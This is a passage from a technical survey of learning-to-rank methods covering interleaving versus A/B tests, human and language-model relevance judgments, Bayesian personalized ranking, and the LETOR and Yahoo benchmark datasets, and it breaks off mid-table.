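The two methods agreed, so the flaw in balanced interleaving evidently did little harm in these comparisons. However, the study covered only one engine with an unusual audience, and deliberate damage to a ranking may be easier to detect than the small improvements that engineers usually test.

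### Agreement with A/B tests and the number of searches

In *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yue extended the evidence on interleaving to two major commercial search engines. The paper also covers a search engine for scientific literature. Until then, only isolated studies had compared interleaving with assessors' judgments and with other tests on live users.

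Interleaving appeals to large search engines mainly because it needs fewer searches than an A/B test. In *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski call A/B tests the gold standard but attribute their low sensitivity to the large differences between users. Some people click on many results and others on hardly any. If the frequent clickers are mostly in one group, that group's ranking looks better. In interleaving, a frequent clicker clicks on results from both rankings, so the habit mostly cancels out.

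Suppose 2% of searches on a shopping site lead to a purchase, and a new ranking raises this to 2.02%, a relative gain of 1%. An A/B test would need about 7.7 million searches in each group, or 15.5 million in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. A method 50 times as sensitive would need about 310,000 in total.

Interleaving also needs many searches when the preference is weak. If the new ranking wins 55% of the searches that have a winner, about 780 such searches give the same 80% chance of detecting the preference. If it wins 51%, about 19,600 are needed.

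In 38 web search experiments with more than 3 billion clicks, Schuth and colleagues found interleaving 10 to 100 times more sensitive than A/B measures. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across 10 experiments, and *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a gain of about 50-fold.

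Interleaving's sensitivity is useful only if its results agree with those of A/B tests, and they don't always. Schuth and colleagues learned better credit functions, which set how much each click counts, and raised agreement with A/B measures by up to 22%, removing more than half of the disagreements. Before that change, interleaving must have contradicted the measure with the 22% gain in at least 18% of comparisons, since agreement above 82% can't rise by 22%. A plain count of clicks is therefore a rather rough guide to A/B test results.

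At Airbnb, interleaving and A/B tests agreed on the direction of the effect in 82% of 29 pairs of tests. With so few pairs, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the A/B tests. When the true effect is close to zero, an A/B estimate can fall on either side of zero by chance, so even a perfect method would disagree with it fairly often.

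One of Airbnb's test rankings moved a random listing from the results to the top, which should clearly make the results worse. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the damage to conversion (how often visitors take an action the site wants, such as booking) with far less data.

These results suggest using interleaving as a filter, with an A/B test to confirm the few candidates that pass. *Interleaved online testing in large scale systems*, a paper by Amazon engineers covering 75 large experiments in online shopping, goes a little further. It argues that because interleaving is so sensitive, engineers can try ideas directly on users and rely less on first screening them with stored data.

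### What interleaving can't measure

An interleaved test gives only a relative result, so two rankings can tie whether both are excellent or both are terrible. A business also cannot readily infer from the share of wins how many more purchases to expect. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* partly addresses this by reporting high correlations between its estimates and the corresponding A/B measures, which allow a rough conversion.

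Each test also compares only two rankings. Comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 tests, but nine are enough to find the best one if the preferences are transitive, because each loser can be dropped. Preferences inferred from clicks aren't guaranteed to be transitive, since each test mixes a different pair of lists. *Interleaved online testing in large scale systems* examines this assumption in theory and with experimental data.

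Effects that extend beyond one list are harder to measure with interleaving. A better ranking may save people a second search, but interleaving can't attribute that saving to either ranking. It also can't show whether one ranking would make people return to the site more often, because everyone in the test has used both. In an A/B test, each group uses one ranking for the whole period, so these differences can appear.

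Interleaving is also poorly suited to testing whole-page changes. Joachims's version requires both rankings' results to look the same, so it can't test a new layout or summary style. Many engines also group results of one kind, such as news or images, to make the page easier to browse. Ordinary interleaving can break up such a group, and users then judge a page that neither engine would have produced.

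Airbnb had a related problem with a change that optimized the set of listings as a whole. Interleaving showed a significant negative effect, but the A/B test showed no change in conversion. A likely reason is that a listing chosen to complement the others, such as a house among several apartments, attracts fewer bookings by itself, and merging the two rankings separates it from the listings it was meant to complement. The A/B test is more reliable for this kind of change, though slower.

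## Graded labels and preference judgments from human assessors, from 2008

Interleaving needs a live search engine with enough users. To build training data, or to test a ranking before anyone uses it, search companies and researchers ask assessors to judge results. An assessor can grade one document at a time on a fixed scale, or look at two documents side by side and choose the better one. Pairwise methods need only preferences between documents, but developers have usually derived these from grades.

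### From grades to training pairs

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation campaign, collects grades by pooling. Research groups submit ranked lists for the same queries, the organizers combine the top results of all the lists, and assessors grade every result in this pool. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) describes the scale for a 2019 TREC task on answering questions. A passage gets grade 4 if it answers the question completely with little extra material, grade 1 if it contains some useful information but no direct answer, and grade 0 if it is irrelevant.

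Only pairs of pages with different grades become training pairs. Suppose assessors grade 20 pages for one query as one Perfect, five Excellent, five Good, five Fair and four Bad. The pages form 190 pairs, of which 154 have different grades.

The other 36 pairs are lost, including the ten pairs of Excellent pages, the candidates for the top of the list. In the TREC task, 55 passages received the highest grade for a question about which foods are high in iron. One lists nine kinds of food, while another describes only broccolini and mentions iron among its nutrients. The first is clearly the better answer, but the two have the same grade, so they provide no training pair.

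The conversion also treats all preferences as equally strong, although the assessors never said they were. Of the 154 pairs, 75 are one step apart on the scale and four are four steps apart. RankNet does not account for this difference, and LambdaRank's weights come from NDCG's formula, not from any judgment of how much better one page is than another.

### Comparing the two kinds of judgment

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) compared grades with direct preferences. Six Microsoft employees with experience in judging web pages worked on 51 queries from the company's search logs. The pages were the top five results from each of three search engines, about 12 different pages per query. For each query, two assessors graded the pages from Bad to Perfect, two chose the better page of each pair, and two did the same but could also mark a preference as definite. Assessors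 could not declare a tie, but they could mark a page as Bad, which removed it from later comparisons.

Two assessors gave a page the same grade only about 43% of the time. Direct preferences were more consistent than preferences derived from grades. When one assessor preferred one page to another, the other assessor agreed in 75% to 77% of cases for direct preferences and 66% to 67% for derived ones. The size of this gap depends on how one treats pairs with equal grades, for which Carterette and colleagues assigned a preference by coin flip. If two assessors would agree on more than 80% of those pairs, derived preferences would be more consistent than direct ones. Agreement that high seems unlikely, since assessors agreed on about 76% of all pairs, and pairs with equal grades should be harder to judge than most.

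The study's table of grade agreement also shows that equal weights are a problem, because a one-step gap between grades is weak evidence of a preference. Suppose one assessor grades page A Good and page B Fair, and a second assessor then grades both. If the second assessor's errors on the two pages are independent, that assessor will put A above B only 46% of the time, tie them 26% of the time and reverse them 28% of the time. If the first assessor's grades are Perfect and Bad, the second assessor will keep the order 96% of the time, although this figure rests on only 24 Perfect grades.

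Asking assessors for the strength of a preference did not solve this problem. When one assessor marked a preference as definite, the other marked a definite preference in the same direction only 13% to 25% of the time.

Assessors took a median of 2.87 seconds to make a preference judgment and 6.33 seconds to assign a grade. Part of the difference comes from the interface, which kept the preferred page on the screen, so the assessor usually had only one new page to read. Even when a page appeared for the first time, the median preference was still faster than the median grade, at 3.89 seconds.

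Each assessor's own preferences were also transitive in over 99% of cases on average. This doesn't mean that preferences pooled from several people would be transitive. But in Hui and Berberich (2017), *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, strict preferences combined from several crowd workers, who are less experienced, were transitive in at least 96% of cases.

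Carterette and colleagues left open whether a ranking function trained on direct preferences does better than one trained on derived ones. Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008), in *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, released direct preferences for part of the LETOR benchmark to support research on such questions.

### The cost of judging pairs

The main objection to preference judgments is their number. Grading n documents takes n judgments, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. The replies to this objection reduce the number in three ways:

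- If preferences are transitive, the assessor can sort the documents instead of comparing every pair. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 69 comparisons for 20 documents.
- Bad documents can be dropped at first sight. In the 2008 study, about 20% of the grades were Bad. For 20 documents, that means four judgments to remove the bad ones and at most 49 to sort the other 16.
- Assessors can order only the top few documents. A knockout tournament among 16 documents finds the best one in 15 comparisons. The second best must have lost to the winner, so finding it takes only a few more. By the formula of Clarke and colleagues, ordering the top k of C documents takes at most C + (k − 1)⌈log₂ C⌉ comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the top five of 16, this is 32.

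The table gives the totals for 20 documents, with times based on the 2008 medians.

| Procedure | Judgments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grade every document | 20 | 127 s |
| Compare every pair | 190 | 545 s |
| Sort all 20 | at most 69 | 198 s |
| Drop four bad documents, sort the rest | at most 53 | 152 s |
| Drop four bad documents, order the top five | at most 36 | 103 s |

Only the last procedure is faster than grading, and the preference times are probably too low, because sorting shows the assessor two new pages more often than the 2008 interface did.

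In the 2008 study, transitivity and the Bad button reduced the 105 pairs among 15 pages to about 40. Finding out which of two search engines is better takes even fewer judgments. Carterette and colleagues chose the most informative pair at each step and stopped once no remaining judgment could change the result, which took about as many judgments as there were pages. They note that training a ranking function may require all the preferences.

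Clarke and colleagues tested the top-few approach on 173 questions from the TREC task, for which assessors had already graded 29,350 passages. For each question, they took the passages with the highest grade and added passages with lower grades until they had at least five candidates, for a total of 2,673. They calculated that reliable assessors would need at most 5,429 preferences to order the top five, which would add 18.5% to the judgments already made.

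Crowd workers needed to make more judgments, because Clarke and colleagues built in repetition to catch mistakes. Workers compared each candidate with at least seven others, and candidates that didn't win most of their comparisons were eliminated. Once nine or fewer remained, workers compared every pair. This took 15,349 preferences and cost $3,880, about 25 cents each.

The researchers also picked the best answer to each question themselves, which took 2,498 judgments and about 27 hours. They averaged 39 seconds per judgment, more than ten times the 2008 median, so how long a preference judgment takes depends heavily on the material. The crowd chose the same best answer as the researchers for 36% of the questions, and the researchers' choice was in the crowd's top five for 82%.

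For nearly a third of the questions, the crowd's favorite passage was not among the highest-graded for that question. Lower-graded passages became candidates only when too few passages had higher grades, so selecting candidates by grade probably excluded some good answers.

The extra preferences changed the comparison of search systems. Under NDCG over the top three results, the best neural system for this task led a traditional word-matching system by 15%, which was not statistically significant. Clarke and colleagues then measured how closely each system's list matched an ideal list that began with the crowd's top five. The neural system led by 97% on this measure, with a p-value below one in a million. The two percentages aren't comparable because the scales differ, but only the preference-based measure showed a statistically significant difference.

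### Language models as assessors

Language models make both graded labels and preference judgments much cheaper to collect. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has replaced human assessors with language models for some of its production labels. The open-source prompt UMBRELA reproduces Bing's method.

Researchers often measure agreement on grades with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. According to the studies that Arabzadeh and Clarke review, kappa between UMBRELA's grades and human ones is 0.3 to 0.4 on a four-point scale and 0.4 to 0.5 on a relevant-or-not label. Kappa between two human assessors can exceed 0.5 on the relevant-or-not label. The models are also more lenient than people. On three years of TREC data, UMBRELA graded 3,063 passages as perfectly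 relevant, and people graded 2,429 that way.

Leniency does little harm to comparisons between search systems if it affects all systems alike. UMBRELA's grades rank systems much as human grades do, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Brazilian Portuguese documents, found the same upward bias. Over the top ten results, its model's labels were good enough to compare systems by NDCG, but not by precision or recall.

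Arabzadeh and Clarke compared grades with preferences using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To collect preferences, they showed the model each pair of passages in both orders and counted a tie if its answers conflicted. When human grades placed one passage in the best category and the other in the irrelevant one, the model's preferences agreed with the human grades 91% of the time, while UMBRELA's grades agreed 79% of the time. But preferences were worse for ranking retrieval systems. Their average Kendall's tau over three years of TREC data was 0.86, compared with 0.90 for both UMBRELA and simple relevance labels.

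Both tests are biased, because the human "preferences" in the first came from grades and the second used NDCG computed from grades as its standard. The first test leaves out pairs with equal human grades, where direct preferences should help most, and counts a tie in the model's grades as a failure to agree. The second favors methods that imitate grading. Arabzadeh and Clarke left a comparison with direct human preferences for later work. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, in which a language model agreed with the majority of human assessors on 87 of 100 pairs of medical passages. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

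A language model's preference can also depend on which document comes first. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on pairs of TREC passages with different human grades. Swapping the order reversed the preference for 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model gave the same answer in both orders, it agreed with the human grades 85% to 93% of the time. When the same models assigned grades, they graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than people did, and their agreement with the human grades was low (kappa of 0.09 to 0.24).

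Asking for each comparison in both orders removes many errors, but it doubles the number of judgments and produces many ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters*, a 2026 study of newer models judging essays and other texts, found that order effects and intransitive results both occur mostly on close pairs. In a typical intransitive result, A tied with B and B tied with C, but there was a clear preference between A and C. This pattern suggests indecision more than a true cycle.

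*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), also by Arabzadeh and Clarke, shows how much the wording of the instructions matters. With prompts written by language models, GPT-4o picked the higher-graded passage in both orders for 85% of pairs. With prompts written by researchers, the average was 58%, and results varied widely between prompts. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that preferences are less sensitive to the prompt than grades are. For GPT-4o, however, their figures suggest the opposite, since agreement on grades hardly varied, though it was low (a kappa of 0.22) and measured on a different scale.

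Context affects grades too, and *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) tries to reduce one such effect. Grades may also reflect superficial features. When Yu, Li and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, the models gave them lower grades. By contrast, the crowd workers in the TREC study were less tolerant of long passages than the researchers were.

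When language models judge material other than search results, preferences seem more reliable than scores for comparing whole systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably such judges can tell systems apart. With scores, adding test items could not raise reliability above a ceiling of 0.60 to 0.80. With preferences, the low end of the estimates was 0.82 or higher. The system shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, so the comparison is fair only if each system appears first equally often.

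Even when a language model makes the judgments, the number of pairs remains a problem. For *SABER-Math*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) wanted fine-grained relevance labels for 1,000 mathematics problems, each with 150 candidate documents and therefore 11,175 possible pairs. They ran a Swiss tournament, in which a language model compared candidates with similar results so far. Twenty rounds take about 1,500 comparisons per problem if each candidate appears once per round. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results and used its scores as the relevance labels.

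## Bayesian personalized ranking for recommendation, 2009

An assessor can judge which of two pages better answers a query, but not which film a stranger would rather watch, so recommender systems learn from each user's own behavior. Few people rate what they buy or watch, but shops and video sites automatically record purchases and views, which researchers call implicit feedback. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) introduced Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), which turns these records into pairwise preferences. It became a standard way to train recommenders.

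### Why zeros are the wrong target

A purchase log contains only positive examples. A customer who has never bought a product may dislike it, may not know it exists, or may be about to buy it. The usual approach in 2009 was to label the products a customer had bought as 1 and all others as 0, then train a model to predict the labels.

Suppose a shop sells products A to E and a customer has bought A and B. A model trained on these purchases learns from labels of 1 for A and B and 0 for the rest. If it fits the labels perfectly, it gives C, D and E the same score, so it can't rank the products the shop might recommend next. Rendle and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can rank new items only because regularization, a penalty on large weights, stops it from fitting the labels exactly.

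BPR assumes instead that the user prefers every chosen item to every unchosen one. In the example, this gives six preferences, with A and B each ranked above C, D and E. BPR assumes nothing about the order of C, D and E, so the model is not trained to score them equally.

This reduces the problem without removing it. Every preference still lowers the scores of C, D and E, and if the model learned an independent score for each customer and product, nothing in the data would put the three in order. The order comes from sharing parameters between customers. If many people who bought A and B also bought D, the model will tend to place D above C and E. A model trained on zeros and ones benefits from the same sharing.

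### The criterion

Let x_ui be the score of item i for user u. BPR looks for the model parameters Θ that are most probable given the preferences. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the probability of the preferences given Θ, multiplied by the prior probability of Θ.

1. BPR treats users as independent and each pair of items as a separate comparison. The probability of the preferences is then a product over all triples (u, i, j) in which user u chose i and not j.
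2. The probability that u prefers i to j is σ(x_ui − x_uj), where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The prior is a normal distribution centered on zero. Its logarithm is −λ‖Θ‖² plus a constant, and a narrower prior means a larger λ.

Taking logarithms gives the quantity to maximize:

Σ ln σ(x_ui − x_uj) − λ‖Θ‖².

The sum in BPR's objective is RankNet's logistic loss with the sign reversed, and the second term is the regularizer. BPR differs from RankNet in where its preferences come from and in having a separate ranking for each user.

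Bayesian personalized ranking assumes that the comparisons are independent only for convenience. If a customer has bought 40 of a shop's 4,000 products, each purchase yields 3,960 preferences, all derived from a single decision.

The criterion is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), computed for each user over pairs of a chosen and an unchosen item. AUC counts a pair as 1 if the scores order it correctly and 0 otherwise, and BPR replaces this count with ln σ. BPR also adds up all triples instead of averaging over users as AUC does, so a customer with 100 purchases has about ten times the influence of one with 10.

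### One learning step

BPR works with any model that scores items for users. The most common choice is matrix factorization, which gives each user a short vector w_u and each item a short vector h_i. The score x_ui is their inner product.

Each learning step draws a random triple (u, i, j) and changes every parameter θ in the three vectors as follows, where α is the step size:

θ ← θ + α[(1 − σ(x_ui − x_uj)) · ∂(x_ui − x_uj)/∂θ − λθ].

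The derivative is h_i − h_j for the user's vector, w_u for the chosen item's vector and −w_u for the unchosen item's vector. (The published algorithm adds λθ instead of subtracting it, which must be a misprint, because it would make the parameters grow.)

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, one step changes three example vectors like this:

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0.5) | (0.976, 0.511) |
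| Chosen item | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.257, 0.428) |
| Unchosen item | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.542, 0.171) |

Before the step, the chosen item scores 0.4 and the unchosen one 0.7, so the pair is misordered. The model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.43, and the push is 0.57. After the step, the scores are 0.47 and 0.62, which halves the gap. The step also changes this user's scores for items outside the triple. An item with the vector (0.1, 0.8) rises from 0.500 to 0.506, while one with the vector (0.8, 0) falls from 0.800 to 0.781. Over many steps, these changes let the model rank items the user has never chosen.

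Drawing triples at random matters because there are so many, about 1.7 billion in the smaller of Rendle and colleagues' two datasets. Going through the data user by user would mean thousands of consecutive steps on the same user and chosen item. Random draws converged much faster, usually after a number of steps proportional to the number of purchases rather than triples.

### The original experiments

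The first dataset came from the online shop Rossmann and had 426,612 purchases of 4,000 products by 10,000 customers. The second was a sample of Netflix data with 565,738 ratings of 5,000 films by 10,000 users. Rendle and colleagues removed the star ratings, so the task was to predict which films a user would rate. A film that a user had given one star therefore counted as preferred to every film that user hadn't rated.

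Rendle and colleagues used BPR to train matrix factorization and a nearest-neighbor model, which scores an item by adding up its similarities to the user's past choices. To test the models, they hid one chosen item for each user and measured the share of unchosen items that ranked below it. They repeated this ten times with different hidden items.

Both BPR models had a higher AUC than every competing method on both datasets. On Netflix, matrix factorization trained with BPR did about as well with vectors of 8 numbers as weighted least squares on zeros and ones did with 128. Ordinary least squares got worse as the vectors grew, because it overfitted.

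BPR optimizes an approximation of AUC, so evaluating with AUC favored it over methods designed to predict labels. AUC is also a poor measure of ranking quality at the top of the list. On Netflix, the best possible single ranking for all users had an AUC of at most 0.88. At that value, about 600 unchosen films rank above the hidden one on average, more than anyone would browse.

### Popular items and missing exposure

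Sampling triples at random pushes popular items up the ranking. In the Rossmann data, with one triple per purchase, a product with 1,000 buyers would appear about 1,000 times as the chosen item and about 100 times as the unchosen one, while a product with 10 buyers would appear about 10 times as chosen and 100 times as unchosen.

Popularity partly reflects what the shop displays. Suppose 20% of customers would buy product A if they saw it, and 20% would buy product B, but the shop shows A to half of its customers and B to only 5%. Then 10% of customers buy A and 1% buy B. If the purchases are independent, 9.9% buy A but not B, and 0.9% buy B but not A. BPR treats these as preferences, so it gets 11 for A for every one for B, though customers like the two equally. If the shop knows how often it showed each product, it can reduce this bias by weighting each purchase by the inverse of the product's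 display rate, as researchers have done with search clicks.

In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain how an item's popularity affects its vector. Each training step pulls a chosen item's vector toward the user's. The pulls on a popular item come from many different people and average out to the direction of a typical user, while the pulls on a niche item come from a few people and point in other directions. In a model trained on the MovieLens-1M film ratings, the items' positions along a single direction had a correlation of 0.99 with their popularity. A few popular films in a user's history can tilt that user's vector toward popular films in general. Liu and colleagues blame BPR for this, but any loss that raises the scores of chosen items produces the same pull, so their argument isn't specific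 to pairwise training.

One remedy is to draw unchosen items in proportion to their popularity, so that popular items also often appear as the less preferred item in a pair. Mnih's *Taxonomy-informed latent factor models for implicit feedback* did this for a 2011 contest on music ratings, drawing the unrated items from the same distribution as the highly rated ones. For the same contest, *Personalized Ranking for Non-Uniformly Sampled Items* (Gantner, Drumond and colleagues, 2012) adapted the BPR criterion to test items that the organizers had not drawn uniformly.

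### Choosing the unchosen item

Most unchosen items are easy to rank below a chosen one. If the chosen item's score is already 5 higher, the gradient with respect to the score difference is only 0.7% of its maximum, so the update barely changes the model. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, gives this as one of two main problems with sampling unchosen items uniformly. The other is that AUC, like Kendall's tau, gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

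LambdaRank's weights would address the second problem, but they require the rank of both items, which is slow to compute in a catalog of millions. WARP, a method designed for recommendation, estimates the rank instead. It draws unchosen items until it finds one that scores above the chosen item or less than 1 below it. If this takes many draws, the chosen item must already be near the top, so WARP makes a smaller update. In 2014, Rendle and Freudenthaler proposed drawing unchosen items more often the higher they currently rank for the user.

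Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting BPR*, tested this adaptive sampling on 9.7 million film ratings from MovieLens-20M. It raised NDCG over the top 100 items from 0.388 to 0.401 and cut training from 350 passes through the data to 85.

The drawback is that the highest-ranked unchosen items are also the best candidates for recommendation. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) cites an argument by the developers of the recommender PinSage that the user would probably like the top-scoring item. The most informative triples are therefore also the most likely to be wrong, and the original objection to zeros applies to training on them. According to *Correct and Weight* (2026), such false negatives also reinforce the biases toward popular and widely displayed items.

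### Replication

Researchers commonly use BPR as a baseline for new recommenders, often running it from open-source libraries. Milogradskii and colleagues compared several of these libraries with the software that BPR's inventors helped develop, and wrote their own version of BPR with adaptive sampling. The table gives NDCG over the top 100 items, multiplied by 100. Mult-VAE, a neural network, and EASE, a linear model, do not use BPR. The Yelp test trains models on earlier activity and evaluates them on later activity.

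| Method | MovieLens-20M | Million Song Dataset | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 19.06 | 5.82 | 1.05 |
| BPR in RecBole | 17.85 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| BPR in LightFM | 18.43 | 5.75 | 0.30 |
| BPR in Implicit | 28.80 | 25.67 | 3.48 |
| BPR in Cornac | 36.91 | 31.14 | 5.66 |
| BPR, new version | 40.12 | 32.89 | 6.08 |
| Mult-VAE | 41.58 | 29.73 | 4.68 |
| EASE | 42.15 | 39.07 | 5.27 |

The BPR implementations in two of the four libraries did worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone. A new method that beats one of these implementations may therefore still be worse than a well-implemented BPR. The new version of BPR beat Mult-VAE on two of the three datasets and EASE on Yelp, but EASE was 19% better on the Million Song Dataset.

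Milogradskii and colleagues suspect that RecBole and LightFM did poorly because they combine uniform draws with optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter. But the new version scored 38.18 on MovieLens-20M, more than twice RecBole's score, with uniform draws and Adam, the optimizer that RecBole uses. The combination can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and something else in these libraries or their settings must account for the rest.

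Most of the libraries use a single regularization constant λ, while the original method has separate ones for users, chosen items and unchosen items. Three constants scored higher on MovieLens-20M (38.83 against 36.65), but a single one scored higher on the Million Song Dataset (31.15 against 27.96), so BPR needs tuning for each dataset.

Pairwise methods can also look better than they are when competing methods are poorly tuned. Milogradskii and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Rendle and others used small changes and careful tuning to greatly improve the weighted least-squares method that BPR had beaten in 2009. Chen and Lin (2024), in *One-Class Matrix Factorization*, reexamined a 2019 claim that a pairwise method consistently beats training on single items. They concluded that the two may perform about equally well and that single-item training still deserves consideration. Although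 that pairwise method was not BPR, these findings weaken the 2009 paper's conclusion that pairs are the right choice for this task.

### Invented preferences and skipped results

Joachims's rule for search clicks also turns choices into preferences, but a search user probably looked at the skipped results before clicking further down, whereas a BPR user has probably never seen most of the catalog. A click on result 3 yields at most two preferences, while a purchase in the Rossmann data yields almost 4,000, each based on much weaker evidence.

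The two methods also err in opposite directions. A model trained only on preferences inferred from skipped results can learn to reverse a good ranking, while BPR's preferences favor items that users managed to find and can reinforce whatever the shop already promotes.

A service that records which items it displayed can avoid assuming preferences about items the user never saw. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a system that applies the RankNet loss only to pairs of items shown in the same session, one with positive feedback and one with negative feedback.

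Rendle explains that a model trained on displayed items is suited to reordering a short list but tends to do poorly when it has to search the whole catalog. Its training never pushes down the scores of items that nobody saw. Large recommenders therefore often use two models. The first learns from implicit feedback, with unchosen items as negatives, and picks a few hundred candidates from the catalog. The second learns from displayed items and puts the candidates in order. The first model only has to get good items onto the short list, so mistakes in their exact order do less harm.

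## Public datasets and the 2010 Yahoo Learning to Rank Challenge

Researchers could test BPR on public film ratings, but web search had no comparable shared data until 2007. RankNet's developers used queries from a commercial search engine, and Joachims used clicks from his own. Nobody else could repeat these experiments or test a competing method on the same pages, so a higher score in one paper could come from a better method or from easier queries. According to the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, by Olivier Chapelle and Yi Chang of Yahoo, the lack of shared data held back research.

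### LETOR and the larger sets

In April 2007, Microsoft Research Asia released LETOR, a package of benchmark data for learning to rank. It contains feature values for each query and document, relevance grades, a fixed split into training and test data, and evaluation tools, so researchers can test a new method without crawling the web or paying assessors. Qin and Liu (2013), in *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets*, date the later versions to December 2007, December 2008 and July 2009. Version 4.0 was an entirely new collection, with queries from TREC and documents from a crawl of about 25 million pages.

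The table compares LETOR with the larger datasets that search companies released later. The sizes for Istella, an Italian search engine, come from *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021), and the rest come from the overview.

| Dataset | Year | Queries | Documents | Documents per query | Grades | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
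| LETOR 3.0, government pages | 2008 | 575 | 568,000 | 988 | 2 | 64 |
| LETOR 3.0, OHSUMED | 2008 | 106 | 16,000 | 151 | 3 | 45 |
| LETOR 4.0 | 2009 | 2,476 | 85,000 | 34 | 3 | 46 |
| Yandex | 2009 | 20,267 | 213,000 | 11 | 5 | 245 |
| Yahoo | 2010 | 36,251 | 883,000 | 24 | 5 | 700 |
| Microsoft MSLR-WEB30K | 2010 | 31,531 | 3,771,000 | 120 | 5 | 136 |
| Istella | 2016 | 33,018 | 10,455,000 | 317 | 5 | 220 |

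LETOR's main weakness was its small number of queries. Version 3.0 split its 575 government queries among six sets, an average of 96 each. Chapelle and Chang considered this too few to show statistically significant differences between methods. Only about 2,000 of the 568,000 documents were relevant, or three or four per query.

Results on such small sets also didn't always carry over to commercial search. Chapelle and Chang cite a 2008 paper on SoftRank, a method that smooths NDCG so that gradient descent can optimize it. SoftRank beat squared-error training by 15.8% on TREC data, but the two did about equally well on a company's own search data.

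LETOR's website also supplied results for standard methods, 12 of them for version 3.0 according to *Is Learning to Rank Worth It?* (2013). Researchers who copied these results saved work but could spread errors, such as the Ranking SVM scores from runs that had stopped too early.

The Microsoft and Istella sets are large enough for researchers to detect much smaller differences. Microsoft Research took the grades for MSLR-WEB30K from labels Bing had retired, and computed features common in research. It also released WEB10K, a random sample of 10,000 of the queries. Istella's data come in three versions, with 3.4 million, 10.5 million and 26.8 million query-document pairs according to the software library TensorFlow.

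### The Yahoo contest

Chapelle and Chang organized the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge to promote two datasets that Yahoo had used to train its own search engine. Chapelle told Communications of the ACM that academic researchers hadn't had much real data to work with. The contest ran from March 1 to May 31, 2010, and had two tracks:

- Track 1 used 29,921 queries from the United States, with 519 features per page.
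- Track 2 used 6,330 queries from an unnamed Asian country, only 1,266 of them for training. Teams could also train on the American data, and the aim was to find out how much that would help.

Yahoo drew the queries at random from its logs, so frequent queries could appear several times. For each query, it pooled the top five results from several search engines, and professional editors graded the pages from 0 (Bad) to 4 (Perfect). A page could be graded Perfect only if it was the destination of a query for a particular site, and fewer than 2% of the pages received that grade. The features included text matches, links, clicks and the age of the page. Yahoo released the feature values but kept the queries, the page addresses and the meaning of each feature secret, because competitors could have used them to copy its features or train on its grades.

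### Expected reciprocal rank

The organizers ranked teams by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which Chapelle and others had introduced in 2009. ERR adapts the cascade model of clicking. A reader who reaches a page with grade y stops there with probability

R(y) = (2^y − 1)/16.

This gives 0 for Bad, 0.06 for Fair, 0.19 for Good, 0.44 for Excellent and 0.94 for Perfect. If the reader stops at rank i, the list earns 1/i, and ERR is the expected value of this reward:

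ERR = Σ_i (1/i) · R(y_i) · (1 − R(y_1)) … (1 − R(y_{i−1})).

Suppose a list ranks a Good page first, an Excellent one second and a Bad one third. The reader stops at the first page with probability 0.19. Otherwise (probability 0.81), the reader goes on to the second page and stops there with probability 0.44. ERR is 0.19 + ½ × 0.81 × 0.44, or 0.365 before rounding the probabilities. Swapping the last two pages lowers it by 0.059, to 0.306.

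If the first page were Perfect instead of Good, the same swap would lower ERR by only 0.005, because 6% of readers would get past the first page. DCG, which is NDCG before normalization, falls by 0.92 in both cases, because a page's contribution depends only on its own grade and rank.

ERR isn't divided by the best possible score, and the grades imply that at most about 40% of the American queries had a Perfect page, so a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that a system was less than half right. ERR and NDCG ranked the track 1 submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, but the two measures had different top systems.

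### Entrants and winners

The contest drew 1,055 registered teams, but only 383 submitted a ranking. Chapelle and Chang suspected that the others just wanted the data. Teams could submit every eight hours and see their scores on a small validation set, but test scores were secret until the end. Track 1 received 3,711 submissions and track 2 received 1,025.

The table shows the top five systems in track 1 and three baselines that the organizers ran on the same test queries.

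| System | Method | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| Burges and six colleagues, Microsoft Research | 12 models, 8 of them LambdaMART | 0.46861 |
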